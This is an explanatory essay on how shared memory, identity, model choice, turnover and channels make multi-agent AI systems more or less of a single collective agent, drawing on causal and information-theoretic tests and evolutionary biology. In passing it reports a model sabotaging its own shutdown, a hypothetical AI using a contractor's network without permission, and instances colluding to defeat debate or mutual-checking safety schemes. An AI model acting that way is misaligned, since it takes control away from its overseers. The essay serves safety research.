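# Design choices that make a multi-agent AI system more or less of a single collective agent

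## What it means for many AI agents to act as one

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that work in the same setting, usually on a common task such as writing a piece of software. Some are effectively several programs running side by side, while others behave so much like a single actor that an observer can best predict them by asking what the group is trying to achieve. Developers influence where a system falls between the two, and five of their choices seem especially likely to matter: whether the agents share a lasting memory, whether each keeps a stable identity, whether they all run on the same model, how often new agents replace old ones, and which channels connect them.

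The basic component of a multi-agent AI system is a language model, a neural network that a company trains on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and runs it in a loop in which it chooses an action, reads the result the tool returns, and chooses again. The AI company Anthropic uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs this process itself, and "workflow" for those in which a programmer has fixed the steps in advance.

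The same model weights can run many times at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own context, which is the text it has read and written so far. Two instances of one model start out alike and diverge as their contexts fill with different material. Neither can read the other's context unless someone builds a way to share it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for AI agents, separates the model from the configured agent (a model plus its instructions, persona and permitted tools) and from the running process. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once.

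*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) distinguishes centralised systems, in which a core agent plans for all the agents, from decentralised ones, in which agents interact as equals, and from hybrids of the two. These structures do not determine whether a system acts as one. A central planner can assign its agents ten unrelated tasks, and a school of fish can evade a predator together without a leader.

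### Performance, agreement, integration and agency

Studies of multi-agent systems measure several properties that are easily confused. A group performs well when it completes its task. Its members agree when they give the same answer. The group is integrated when each member's behaviour depends on what the others do. It is a collective agent when treating it as one agent pursuing a goal predicts its joint behaviour well. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies this last definition, which is behavioural and does not require the members to have shared intentions or think about one another.

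A multi-agent system can perform well without agreement among its agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent takes a user's question and creates several other agents that search in parallel. If each searcher covers a different part of the question, they have nothing to agree about, and the lead agent can still assemble a good answer from their findings.

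Agents can also agree without being integrated. Suppose someone asks a hundred instances of one model, in separate sessions, for the capital of Australia. They all answer Canberra because they have the same weights. If ninety-nine were switched off, the last one would still answer Canberra. These instances form an aggregate, a set of agents whose combined behaviour is only the sum of what each does separately.

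A group can also be integrated without pursuing anything as a group. Jørgensen and colleagues mention AI agents that share a resource and quickly exhaust it under competitive pressure. Each agent's use affects how much is left for the others, so their behaviour is thoroughly interdependent. But each agent is acting sensibly for itself, and it would be odd to say that the group was trying to exhaust the resource.

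The same paper gives a small example of real collective agency from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In a standard design called an "actor-critic" system, the actor chooses actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic adjusts its scores to match the reward actually received. Neither part is maximising the reward, but the pair behaves as if it were. The two parts have different objectives, so collective agency does not require the parts to share an objective.

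A group of AI agents can act as one and still perform badly. A company whose departments all work hard on a doomed product is still pursuing a goal. Similarly, AI agents could coordinate closely on something their operator never asked for, and so score poorly on the operator's test.

Some experimental evidence suggests that these properties can occur separately. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, the numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the only feedback was that the total was too high or too low. The agents could not talk to each other. Identical strategies do badly in this game because if all ten agents respond to "too high" by subtracting five, the total drops by fifty and may overshoot, and then they all add five again. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets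 of instructions. Success rates did not differ significantly between them, but the internal structure of the groups did. Groups with plain instructions showed coupling over time without much alignment on the goal, while groups whose members had personas and instructions to think about what the others might do behaved more like an integrated unit. However, the study used only one artificial game, and its main results come from a single model, GPT-4.1.

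The corporation is probably the most familiar collective agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats it as the standard case, since the law treats the company itself as an agent that owns property, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name. But legal status and behaviour can differ. A registered company whose divisions constantly undo each other's work is one agent in law but may not meet the behavioural definition, which an unregistered gang may meet despite having no legal status.

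Collective individuality is the degree to which a group is integrated, bounded and persistent enough to count as one unit. Biologists study it in the evolution of single cells into multicellular organisms. A crowd that rushes to lift a car off an injured cyclist has a clear goal but little collective individuality, because it has hardly any boundary and disperses after two minutes.

### What counts as one AI

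The members of a human group are usually easy to identify, because each person has one body. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* argues that AI systems are in this respect more like plants. Pando is a grove in Utah of around 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that grow from a single root system. Each trunk looks like an individual, because cutting one down leaves the others standing. But the whole grove is also a single organism, by some estimates the largest on Earth.

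"The AI" could refer to at least four things. The first is the instance, which exists for a conversation or a task. The second is the model's weights, which all the instances share. People usually mean the weights when they ask whether a model could copy itself out of a data centre. The third is the character that a model plays. The same weights can support a helpful assistant and a sneaky one, and Kulveit thinks developers could probably recreate a given character on a different model with enough training data, something with no close human equivalent. The fourth is the whole deployment, including its memory, its tools and any helper agents it has started. Kulveit also considers all of today's leading models together, because their similar training might make them a loosely coordinated "superorganism".

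The choice has legal consequences. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (*How to Count AIs*, 2026) imagine a household in 2030 that asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to speed up its internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and one of the AIs uses a defence contractor's network without permission. The question is whether this case involves one Claude or eighteen.

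Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should use goals to decide what counts as a single agent. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But the law has to treat them as one agent if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, because punishing only one of them then achieves nothing. This test fits the behavioural definition of a collective agent well, but Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply, because two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

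The unit also matters for shutting systems down. Ending a conversation ends any goal that belongs to that conversation alone, but it barely affects a goal shared by every instance of the model, since other instances can carry on. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly to reduce the risk that they resist being switched off. Arbel and colleagues point out that this will only help if the weights are the right unit. They cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that this was the only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to copies of themselves. That is possible,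 but the wording could also have changed the models' behaviour for simpler reasons, such as its resemblance to stories about survival.

Kulveit has a different worry, about safety schemes that set AIs to check or compete against one another. A person who holds a toothpick in each hand and tries to make the hands fight will find it hard to do honestly, because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about what the left is going to do. Two instances of one model might be in a similar position. Each could predict what the other will do and use that prediction to make its own choice, so that they coordinate without communicating. The essay offers this as an intuition, without experimental evidence. If it is right, cutting every channel between two agents does not necessarily make them independent.

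The right unit depends on the purpose. For questions of design, the configured agent is a convenient starting point because it is what developers add, remove and connect.

### Goals and capabilities that no member has

The safety concern is that several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form what Jørgensen and colleagues call a "super-agent", with goals and capabilities distinct from those of any member. Agents with individually harmless skills might together get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. This would not require collective agency, because a person directing the agents could supply the plan. A goal held only by the group is a stranger possibility, and in that case it matters a great deal whether the group is a collective agent.

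In either case, tests of one model at a time could miss the problem. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) describes an experiment in which groups of three agents discussed moral dilemmas over several rounds and then reflected privately. The groups' judgements became more utilitarian, which suggests that aligning each model separately (training it to act on the values its developers intend) will not guarantee an aligned group. The result shows that conversation between agents can change what they endorse, though a shift in judgement is not yet a group goal.

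### Ten coding agents and five design choices

A company that used ten AI agents to maintain its payroll software would have to decide on each of the five design variables. The table gives two opposite choices for each.

| Design variable | What it covers | Expected to favour unity | Expected to favour a loose collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | A store that several agents read and write and that outlasts any one agent's session | All ten read and update one project log | There is no log, and an agent's notes disappear when its session ends |
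| Stable identity | Whether a member keeps its name, role and record | Agent 4 is always the database specialist, and the others have a record of its work | Agents are anonymous and take whatever task comes next |
| Underlying models | Whether the members run on the same trained model or on different ones (heterogeneity) | All ten run on one model | The ten run on models from several companies |
| Turnover | The rate at which members leave and others replace them | The same ten agents stay for months | The company replaces each agent after one task |
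| Channels | Any route by which one agent's output can affect another, including a shared environment | Every agent can message every other, and all work on the same code | Each agent works on a private copy, and a human merges the results |

Suppose Agent 4 discovers that the software rounds overtime pay incorrectly. In the first arrangement, it records the error in the log and messages Agent 7, which is about to change the payslips, and Agent 7 waits. If Agent 4 can't complete the repair, another agent reads the log and takes over. An observer could predict much of this by assuming only that the team is trying to get the payroll right.

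In the second arrangement, the agent fixes its private copy and its session ends. Two days later another agent finds the same error and fixes it differently, and a human has to choose between the two versions. The payroll may still be correct if the human is careful. The observer needs to know ten separate assignments to predict what these agents will do.

Real systems mix these settings. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents, all instances of Claude, wrote a compiler in a shared codebase without active human intervention. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 for each place on the team, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The shared codebase was itself a channel, since what one agent wrote changed what the next one found. Biologists call this kind of indirect coordination through traces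 in the environment stigmergy; ants do it with scent trails. The team's success in building the compiler is not enough to establish how far the sixteen agents had become a single collective agent.

The expectations in the table are common sense, but they need to be tested against the evidence, and some could easily be wrong. Running every agent on the same model makes agreement likely, but the instances that all answered Canberra had no influence on one another, and in Riedl's game identical strategies were a handicap. Ten different specialists who cannot do each other's jobs might depend on one another more than ten copies would. Stable identities could bind a team together or make each agent protective of its own role. Low turnover may matter less than it seems, since, as Arbel and colleagues note, a corporation can persist after every part of it has changed. The effect of one variable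 may also depend on another. If the company replaces its agents every day, the log may be the only way to carry a plan from one week to the next, whereas a team that never changes might not need a log.

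## Formal tests of whether a group is one agent

Testing whether a shared log or a common model makes ten payroll agents more unified requires a way to measure unity. Theorists have developed two main approaches, which can give opposite results for the same group. A causal test compares the group with a simple model containing a single agent and checks whether that model still predicts the group's behavior after someone changes the group's circumstances. Information measures use a record of what the members did to describe how knowledge about an outcome is spread among them.

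### Replacing many agents with one

Jørgensen and colleagues define collective agency using causal models. A causal model consists of variables joined by arrows, with a rule that sets each variable's value from the variables pointing to it. Unlike a table of past data, it predicts the effect of an intervention, in which someone sets a variable by hand. For example, a causal model of a heating system predicts how the room's temperature will change if someone jams the valve open, even if nobody has ever done so.

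A causal game is a causal model in which some variables are decisions and some are utilities, the quantities that the decision-makers want to be high. The version used here also gives every variable a "mechanism", which represents the rule that produces its value. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy, which specifies what the agent would do in each situation it might face. A policy can depend on other mechanisms. For example, a shopkeeper who learns that customers have become more sensitive to price will adopt a new pricing policy.

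An agent is then a decision whose policy responds rationally to some utility. There are several notions of rationality, but the main one is best response:

chosen policy = the policy with the highest expected utility, holding all other mechanisms as they are

This has to be true in every context, including those that never arise. A stone that happens to lie in the best possible place does not meet this condition, because it would lie there even if the payoffs were reversed.

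The definition counts anything as a rational agent if its utility is constant, because every action is then equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it acts differently on the same observations under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Even then, behaviour does not generally reveal a unique utility. A group might act as if it were minimising payroll errors when it is minimising complaints, and the two goals would lead to different behaviour only when an error benefited the employees. The framework also describes equilibria, in which the policies have already settled, and leaves out learning, so a group that passes the test today may still lack stable values.

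To get from individuals to groups, the analyst compares a detailed model, which contains every member, with a simple model in which one decision-maker replaces them. Two translations connect the models. One, written τ, summarises detailed outcomes as simple outcomes, and the other, written ω, turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers,

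τ(outcome of the detailed model after *y*) = outcome of the simple model after ω(*y*)

where both sides are probability distributions. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the simple model also has a counterpart in the detailed one. The group is a collective agent if the single decision-maker in the simple model qualifies as an agent.

The actor-critic pair is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the actor has two actions, A and B, and the world ends up in either a good state, which pays a reward 90% of the time, or a bad state, which pays 20% of the time. Action A leads to the good state with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.3. The critic makes its predictions as accurate as possible by scoring each action at its expected reward:

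- A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76
- B: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The actor picks A because it has the higher score. If someone swaps the payouts of the two states, the critic's scores become 0.34 for A and 0.69 for B, and the actor switches to B. A single agent seeking the reward would make the same choices as the actor in both cases, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any probabilities.

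This also solves a puzzle about incentives. The actor and critic as a pair have a reason to influence the state of the world, because the state determines the reward. Yet a standard method for reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither has such a reason individually.

### Shared goals and identical agents

Jørgensen and colleagues show that a group can fail the test even when all its members want the same thing. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share a single payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But two best-responding agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, since either one would lose by switching alone. The abstraction fails because the pair has two possible equilibria, while the single agent has only one.

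The result changes if each agent acts as a "first mover", choosing on the assumption that the other will adapt to it. Both then choose 1, and the pair counts as one agent. This reasoning may be more realistic for AI agents than for people, because AI agents may be dealing with copies of themselves or be able to read each other's parameters. Using the same underlying model for every agent might therefore help a group become a collective agent, which fits Kulveit's suspicion that instances can coordinate without a channel. Experiments are needed to find out whether real instances reason this way.

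The paper also proves that some groups cannot be agents in any interesting sense. Its Proposition 16 concerns a strong abstraction that represents a group as one decision-maker, and it has two conditions:

- **No lost detail.** The summary of the variables that the group's decision directly depends on never merges two different situations into one. (In mathematical terms, the mapping is injective.)
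- **Fixed policies.** Every member has an "independent mechanism", which means that its policy stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are.

If both conditions hold, the decision-maker in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent. This is because members with fixed policies act the same way on the same information, regardless of changes elsewhere. Since the summary loses no detail, the same is true of the group as a whole, whereas a non-trivial agent would sometimes act differently.

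A thousand identical copies that never respond to anything outside themselves therefore do not form a non-trivial collective agent, however closely their behaviour matches, because they do not adapt. The same is true of a thousand different agents with fixed policies.

A fixed policy can still produce varied behaviour. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, but its policy is fixed, because it would do the same if someone connected it to an air conditioner by mistake. Language-model agents are harder to classify, because their policy can be identified in more than one way. All instances of a deployed model might be said to have fixed policies, since the model's weights do not change. But an instance that reads about a new overtime law may work out a new approach to payroll, and an analyst could reasonably treat that approach as the policy.

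The condition about lost detail prevents a different mistake. A team might always repair arithmetic errors and always ignore spelling errors. If the simple model records only that "someone reported an error", the team will seem to become more diligent when the proportion of arithmetic errors rises, even though no member has changed its policy.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could support AI safety via debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Debate may stop working if the debaters collude. However, the proposition does not cover debaters that adapt their strategy to their opponent or the judge, as good debaters presumably would.

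### Five countries and three ways of voting

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly, so it is useful to measure how close they come. Jørgensen and colleagues did this in a simulation with 1,000 citizens in five countries, the smallest with 99 citizens and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. Citizens thus benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from everyone's. The interventions reduced *a* for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

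The detailed model finds an equilibrium among all the citizens. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in their country's. The researchers then tested it on 500 new interventions against a baseline that predicted no effect.

| Voting rule | How the country decides | Error with each country as one agent | Baseline error | Change in error |
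|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | The preferences of one randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

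The VCG result is expected, because the citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same form as the country's. The abstraction is therefore exact in theory, and the remaining error comes from the fitting. The median result is better evidence because nothing guaranteed it.

The random dictator case is harder to interpret. At any moment the country pursues a coherent goal, that of whoever is in charge. But a single lasting goal fails to predict the country's behavior, and much of the error comes from the random choice of dictator. A multi-agent system might have a similar problem if it kept replacing its lead agent with others that had different priorities.

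The citizens were the same under all three rules, so the differences must come from how the countries combined the citizens' preferences. This suggests that in a multi-agent AI system, the procedure for merging agents' outputs may matter as much as the choice of agents. But the simulation contained no language models, and each country voted on only one number. Majority votes on several connected questions can contradict one another, which would make a group harder to describe as a single agent.

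### Synergy and redundancy

The information approach begins with the bit, the amount of uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between two variables, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

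Redundancy is what either source would reveal separately. Synergy is what only the two together reveal.

Suppose two payroll agents notice the same bug, and each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to submit a repair. If exactly one submits a repair, the software is fixed. If neither does, the bug remains, and if both do, the repairs conflict and the software stays broken. The result follows the "exclusive-or" function from logic, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. The odds of a fix are still even if you know what only one agent did, but knowing what both did determines the result. All the information about the result is therefore synergy, because it is available only from the two agents' choices together.

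Now suppose the two agents read the same randomly chosen instruction to use either the old tax table or the new one, and the payslips follow that instruction. Either agent's choice reveals the outcome completely, so the other agent's choice adds no further information.

| Example | Information from either agent alone | Information from both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
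| Copied bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In less extreme cases the answer depends on how one defines redundancy, since the equations leave one quantity undetermined. A common choice is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Suppose a software change goes live only if both agents approve it, and each agent decides by tossing a coin. Together their decisions carry 0.811 bits about the outcome, and each alone carries 0.311 bits. The common definition therefore gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) instead define synergy as the most one could disclose about the outcome without revealing either agent's decision, which gives only 0.311 bits for the same case. A synergy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which definition was used.

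Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters. This seems a sensible minimum requirement, but synergy alone is not evidence of coordination. The two agents tossing coins over a repair paid no attention to each other, and their one full bit of synergy came from how the software combined their actions.

### Measuring a group of ten

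A complete decomposition becomes impractical at about six sources because the number of terms grows extremely fast, so Riedl used three partial measures for his groups of ten. He recorded how far each agent's guess was from an equal share of the hidden target, sorted these deviations into high and low, and used the group's total error as the group-level variable, V.

The pairwise measure is the synergy in the information that two agents' present states provide about their joint future state. Riedl takes the median over all pairs. The measure needs no group-level variable, but it cannot detect synergy among three or more agents.

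The whole-group measure compares the group with the sum of its members:

I(V now; V later) − the sum over all agents of I(agent now; V later)

A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its future better than the members' separate contributions can explain.

The triplet measure has two parts. I₃ is the information that three agents together provide about the later value of V. G₃ is I₃ minus the information that the best pair among them provides. A high I₃ with a G₃ near zero means that the three agents together predict the group's future well, but the best pair predicts it almost as well.

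To check that the scores reflected more than chance, Riedl recalculated them after shuffling the data. One shuffle broke the link between agents and their identities. Another shifted the agents' histories in time, which preserved each agent's own pattern but destroyed its alignment with the others. These checks are needed because small samples tend to inflate estimates of synergy. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the whole-group test at the usual threshold, although the evidence pooled across groups was very strong. The measure therefore seems more useful for comparing many groups than for deciding whether any one group qualifies.

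The whole-group measure also has a serious blind spot. Imagine ten agents in perfect lockstep. A fair coin toss at the start of each run gives all ten the same bit, and they keep it for the rest of the run. Over many runs, the group's present state carries 1 bit about its future. So does each agent's. The score is therefore

1 − 10 = −9 bits

The group's score is strongly negative, even though the group looks as unified as any group could be, because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative score as inconclusive. For the same group, the pairwise measure gives zero synergy, I₃ is one bit, and G₃ is zero. If the agents held the same bit in every run, like the instances that always answer Canberra, every measure would be zero, because a constant carries no information.

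Riedl also warns that a positive synergy score does not imply sophisticated thought or consciousness, because synergy can arise in very simple systems. The score also does not show that a team would do better than one agent working alone, which his study was not designed to test. The causal test does not establish either.

### A common cause or mutual influence

The ten agents could be in lockstep for quite different reasons. They might all have read the same stored bit, which would be a common cause of their agreement. Nine might be copying the tenth, or each might be adjusting to all the others. These arrangements could leave identical records, and any measure calculated from the records alone would then give the same result for all of them.

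An experimenter can test whether one agent is influencing the others by flipping its bit. If the others follow, it was influencing them, and if nothing else changes, it was not.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, makes this idea precise for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update in steps by a fixed rule. Two exact copies of a pattern have the same content, so no analysis of their content can distinguish them. They are separate individuals because a disturbance to one need not reach the other. He says region A "transmits" to region B if, for at least three-quarters of the possible changes to A, B's later state and a few extra bits of information are enough to work out the change. A short program must also be able to locate B. A is "separated" from B if, for at least three-quarters of the changes, B's later state reveals almost nothing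 about them.

Doubrovinski proves that under one simple cellular automaton rule, a square pattern splits into four separated individuals within a number of steps equal to its side length. He also proves that neither the record of a system's behaviour nor the record of which interventions make a difference is enough to identify its individuals. Cellular automata are deterministic and much simpler than language models, but the same basic point applies to copies of a running agent, since a change to one will not reach the others without a channel between them.

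With language-model agents, a researcher could plant a false note in one agent's context and see whether the others behave differently. This test would take many runs because outputs vary randomly. Riedl's experiment did not include this kind of intervention. He assigned the instructions at random, so he could draw causal conclusions about their effects, but he calculated synergy from the agents' ordinary behaviour. The two explanations are also hard to separate in his game. The message "too high" is a common cause, since all ten agents receive it, but it is also a channel between them, because every agent's guess helps to determine it.

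The distinction is especially important when comparing groups that run on one model with groups that mix models, since instances of one model may behave alike even without being connected. To measure the effect of the connections, a researcher would need to observe the same agents without communication channels between them.

### Where the group ends

The measures so far take the membership of the group for granted. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, wanted a method that could discover individuals without assuming in advance where they begin and end. Their proposal is that an individual carries information about itself from the past into the future. They divide the information about a system's next state into two parts:

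I(system now, surroundings now; system next) = I(system now; system next) + I(surroundings now; system next | system now)

A system's autonomy is the information its present state provides about its next state. Its non-closure is the information its surroundings add once the system's present state is known. High autonomy with low non-closure suggests that the analyst has drawn the system's boundary in the right place.

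If an analyst counts only the ten payroll agents as the system and their project log as part of its surroundings, non-closure will be high when the agents consult the log before every task, because no one could predict their next steps without reading it. Moving the log inside the boundary should reduce non-closure and increase autonomy. By this standard, a shared memory can be part of the individual, much as a notebook might be for a person with amnesia. The team could also replace all its agents and remain the same individual, as long as the new agents continued from the log.

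The search for the best boundary can be long. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and its surroundings, or 2,046 for ten agents and a log. Autonomy alone cannot identify the best division, because it never falls when the system grows. Krakauer and colleagues therefore stop expanding the system when adding another variable no longer improves its prediction of its own future. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* describes a stricter version, in which an individual must predict its own future better than any of its parts can, and any addition must make the prediction worse.

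The ten agents in lockstep show why the stopping rule matters. The group's past predicts its future perfectly, so its autonomy is as high as possible. But the same is true of each agent alone, so adding a second agent improves nothing. The search would stop at one agent and leave out the other nine.

The method allows for degrees of individuality, and for individuals inside other individuals, like cells in a body. It also leaves open how to divide credit for a prediction between a system and its surroundings. If a team's next state is the exclusive-or of its present state and an incoming request, neither the present state nor the request predicts the next state alone. The team's autonomy is zero on the accounting above, but a full bit if we first count what the surroundings predict and then measure what the team adds. The later journal version of *The information theory of individuality*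 uses this ambiguity to distinguish two kinds of individuality. "Organismal" individuality counts the information that a system holds alone or shares with its surroundings, while "colonial" individuality counts what it holds alone plus its synergy with them. A payroll team with its own long-term plan would be closer to an organism, and one that continually adapted to incoming requests would be closer to a colony.

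However, a system's current state can predict its future well even if the system has no goal. A box of old records that differs from office to office but never changes would have high autonomy. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that individuals also need some robustness, such as a way of correcting deviations. The result also depends on the choice of variables and timescale. Agents that look independent from minute to minute may be following one plan from week to week.

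### When the tests disagree

Four small groups show how much the tests' results can differ. In the second group, a coin toss determines which of two options has the higher reward, and both agents see the result and choose the better option. They act as first movers, so they count as one agent on the causal test. But each agent's choice fully reveals the outcome, so there is no synergy.

| Group | Does one goal predict it under intervention? | Synergy between two members | Does changing one member affect another? |
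|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents toss separate coins, and the repair works if exactly one acts | No | 1 bit | No |
| Two agents with a shared goal each expect the other to adapt | Yes | 0 bits | No |
| Ten agents read one stored bit and keep it | No | 0 bits | No |
| Nine agents always copy a tenth | No | 0 bits | Yes, if the change is to the tenth |

So neither synergy nor collective agency requires the other. The causal test is more direct, because the definition of a collective agent is about predicting a group's behaviour from its goal. Information measures are easier to apply and can show how a group is organised, but a high score is weak evidence of agency unless interventions support it. Riedl and Rosas see the two approaches as complementary, because a causal abstraction does not show whether the information in a group is redundant or synergistic.

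The two approaches lead to different advice for developers. Riedl and Rosas argue that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundancy, and they recommend distinct roles or personas for synergy. On the causal test, however, identical agents that anticipate one another may be among the easiest to turn into a single agent. Shared memory raises a similar conflict. Riedl and Rosas say that full visibility lowers synergy, since agents that can all see everything have less to contribute separately. But a log that every agent reads could help a team respond to new circumstances as one agent would.

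Turnover should matter most in groups that depend on synergy, where some information exists only in the combination of several members. Losing one of those members can destroy that information. By contrast, if ten agents always hold the same bit, the group could lose nine of them and still have it.

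## What evolutionary biology says turns a group into an individual

The best-studied cases of groups becoming individuals are in biology. The cells of animals and plants descend from single cells that lived and reproduced alone. Honeybee colonies, in which most members never breed, evolved from solitary insects. Biologists call this change a transition in individuality. To explain why it happened in some lineages and not in others, they consider questions that also come up in designing a multi-agent system, such as how alike the members are and how often outsiders join.

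*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) defines a completed transition by two conditions. First, the members can no longer reproduce except as part of the group (mutual dependence). Second, the group has so little internal conflict that a biologist can treat it as a single organism maximising its fitness, or success in leaving descendants. The second condition is close to the definition of a collective agent, with fitness as the goal.

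Some groups meet only one of the conditions. Social aphids have little internal conflict, but their queens could breed without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees in a colony depend on one another, but 5% to 14% of them wastefully compete to become queens. Human societies meet neither condition.

A group can also be united for some purposes and divided for others. West and colleagues mention the ant *Formica exsecta*, whose colonies forage and clear waste as one unit, while the queen and the workers conflict over the ratio of male to female offspring. A team of AI agents might likewise fix bugs as one unit but compete for a limited computing budget.

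### Relatedness and the single-cell bottleneck

An animal that helps others at its own expense leaves fewer offspring, so natural selection should remove helpfulness unless the benefit somehow comes back. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which helping relatives can spread:

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the recipient, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely than average they are to share a gene. A gene for helping can spread because many of the recipients also carry it.

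A transition in individuality requires the members of a group to help each other with almost no conflict. West and colleagues argue that this happens when a helper is as closely related to the offspring it helps to raise as it would be to its own. Raising either kind of offspring then passes on the helper's genes equally well, so selection favours whatever produces the most offspring overall. They argue that a larger benefit from cooperation can't make up for lower relatedness.

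Cells in an animal's body meet the condition because they all descend from one fertilised egg, a stage biologists call a single-cell bottleneck. The bottleneck makes the cells nearly identical genetically, and any mutant that harms the body has to arise afresh in each generation. Slime moulds instead form groups by gathering cells that were living separately. The cells in a group can still be closely related, but slime moulds have never become permanently multicellular.

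Insect colonies can't usually be clones because insects mostly reproduce sexually. *Multicellularity in animals* compares the bottleneck to strict monogamy. If a queen mates with only one male in her life, her offspring are related to their full siblings by ½ on average, the same as they would be to their own offspring. Siblings with different fathers would be related by only ¼. Colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only under strict monogamy. The queens of some species later began to mate with several males, but by then the workers already depended on the colony. So a group may need more similarity to become an individual than to remain one.

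### Policing, specialisation and inheritance

Groups can also reduce conflict by making competition useless. Honeybee workers destroy eggs laid by other workers, so a worker gains almost nothing by laying. West and colleagues think this kind of policing played a limited role in most transitions within a species, because clones and monogamous families had little competition to suppress. They treat policing in bees, ants and wasps as an important exception.

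Division of labour evolves when specialising makes members more efficient. Suppose two members each have one unit of effort to divide between feeding and defence, and the return on each task is the square of the effort a member puts into it. If both split their effort evenly, the group gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from each task. If one only feeds and the other only defends, the group gets 1 from each task. But if the return is the square root of the effort, two generalists produce about 1.41 on each task, while two specialists still produce 1. Specialisation raises the group's output when returns accelerate and can lower it when they diminish.

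Extreme specialisation can make members of a group depend on each other. In the more advanced termite species, a queen can't raise young without workers, and the workers can't breed. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes a stricter view, proposed by the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, that a colony becomes a superorganism when its workers' bodies irreversibly commit them to their role. Few AI agents would meet this standard, since a developer can turn a database specialist into a tester by changing its instructions.

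Members also need signals to coordinate their work, but signals make it possible to cheat. A bacterium could benefit from its neighbours' response to a chemical signal without doing its own share. West and colleagues report experiments in which selection favoured this kind of signalling when relatedness was high and acted against it when relatedness was low. So more communication is not enough to unify a group whose members have conflicting interests.

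Finally, natural selection can act on groups only if they differ, some leave more descendant groups than others, and the descendants resemble their parents. A single-cell bottleneck helps meet the last requirement, because a group that grows from one cell tends to resemble the group that cell came from. According to *Trait heritability in major transitions*, groups can pass on some traits more faithfully than their members do, although the paper's models assume that the members are genetically identical.

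### Kin and unlike partners

The biologist David Queller divided transitions into two types. Fraternal transitions unite close relatives, such as the cells of an animal. Egalitarian transitions unite unlike partners, sometimes from different species. The cells of all animals and plants arose through an egalitarian transition, in which an ancient microbe took in a bacterium. The bacterium's descendants are now mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy.

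According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, fraternal transitions begin mainly because of economies of scale, and egalitarian ones mainly because of complementary functions. Relatives can gain from being numerous even if they all do the same thing, whereas unlike partners usually join because each can do something the other can't.

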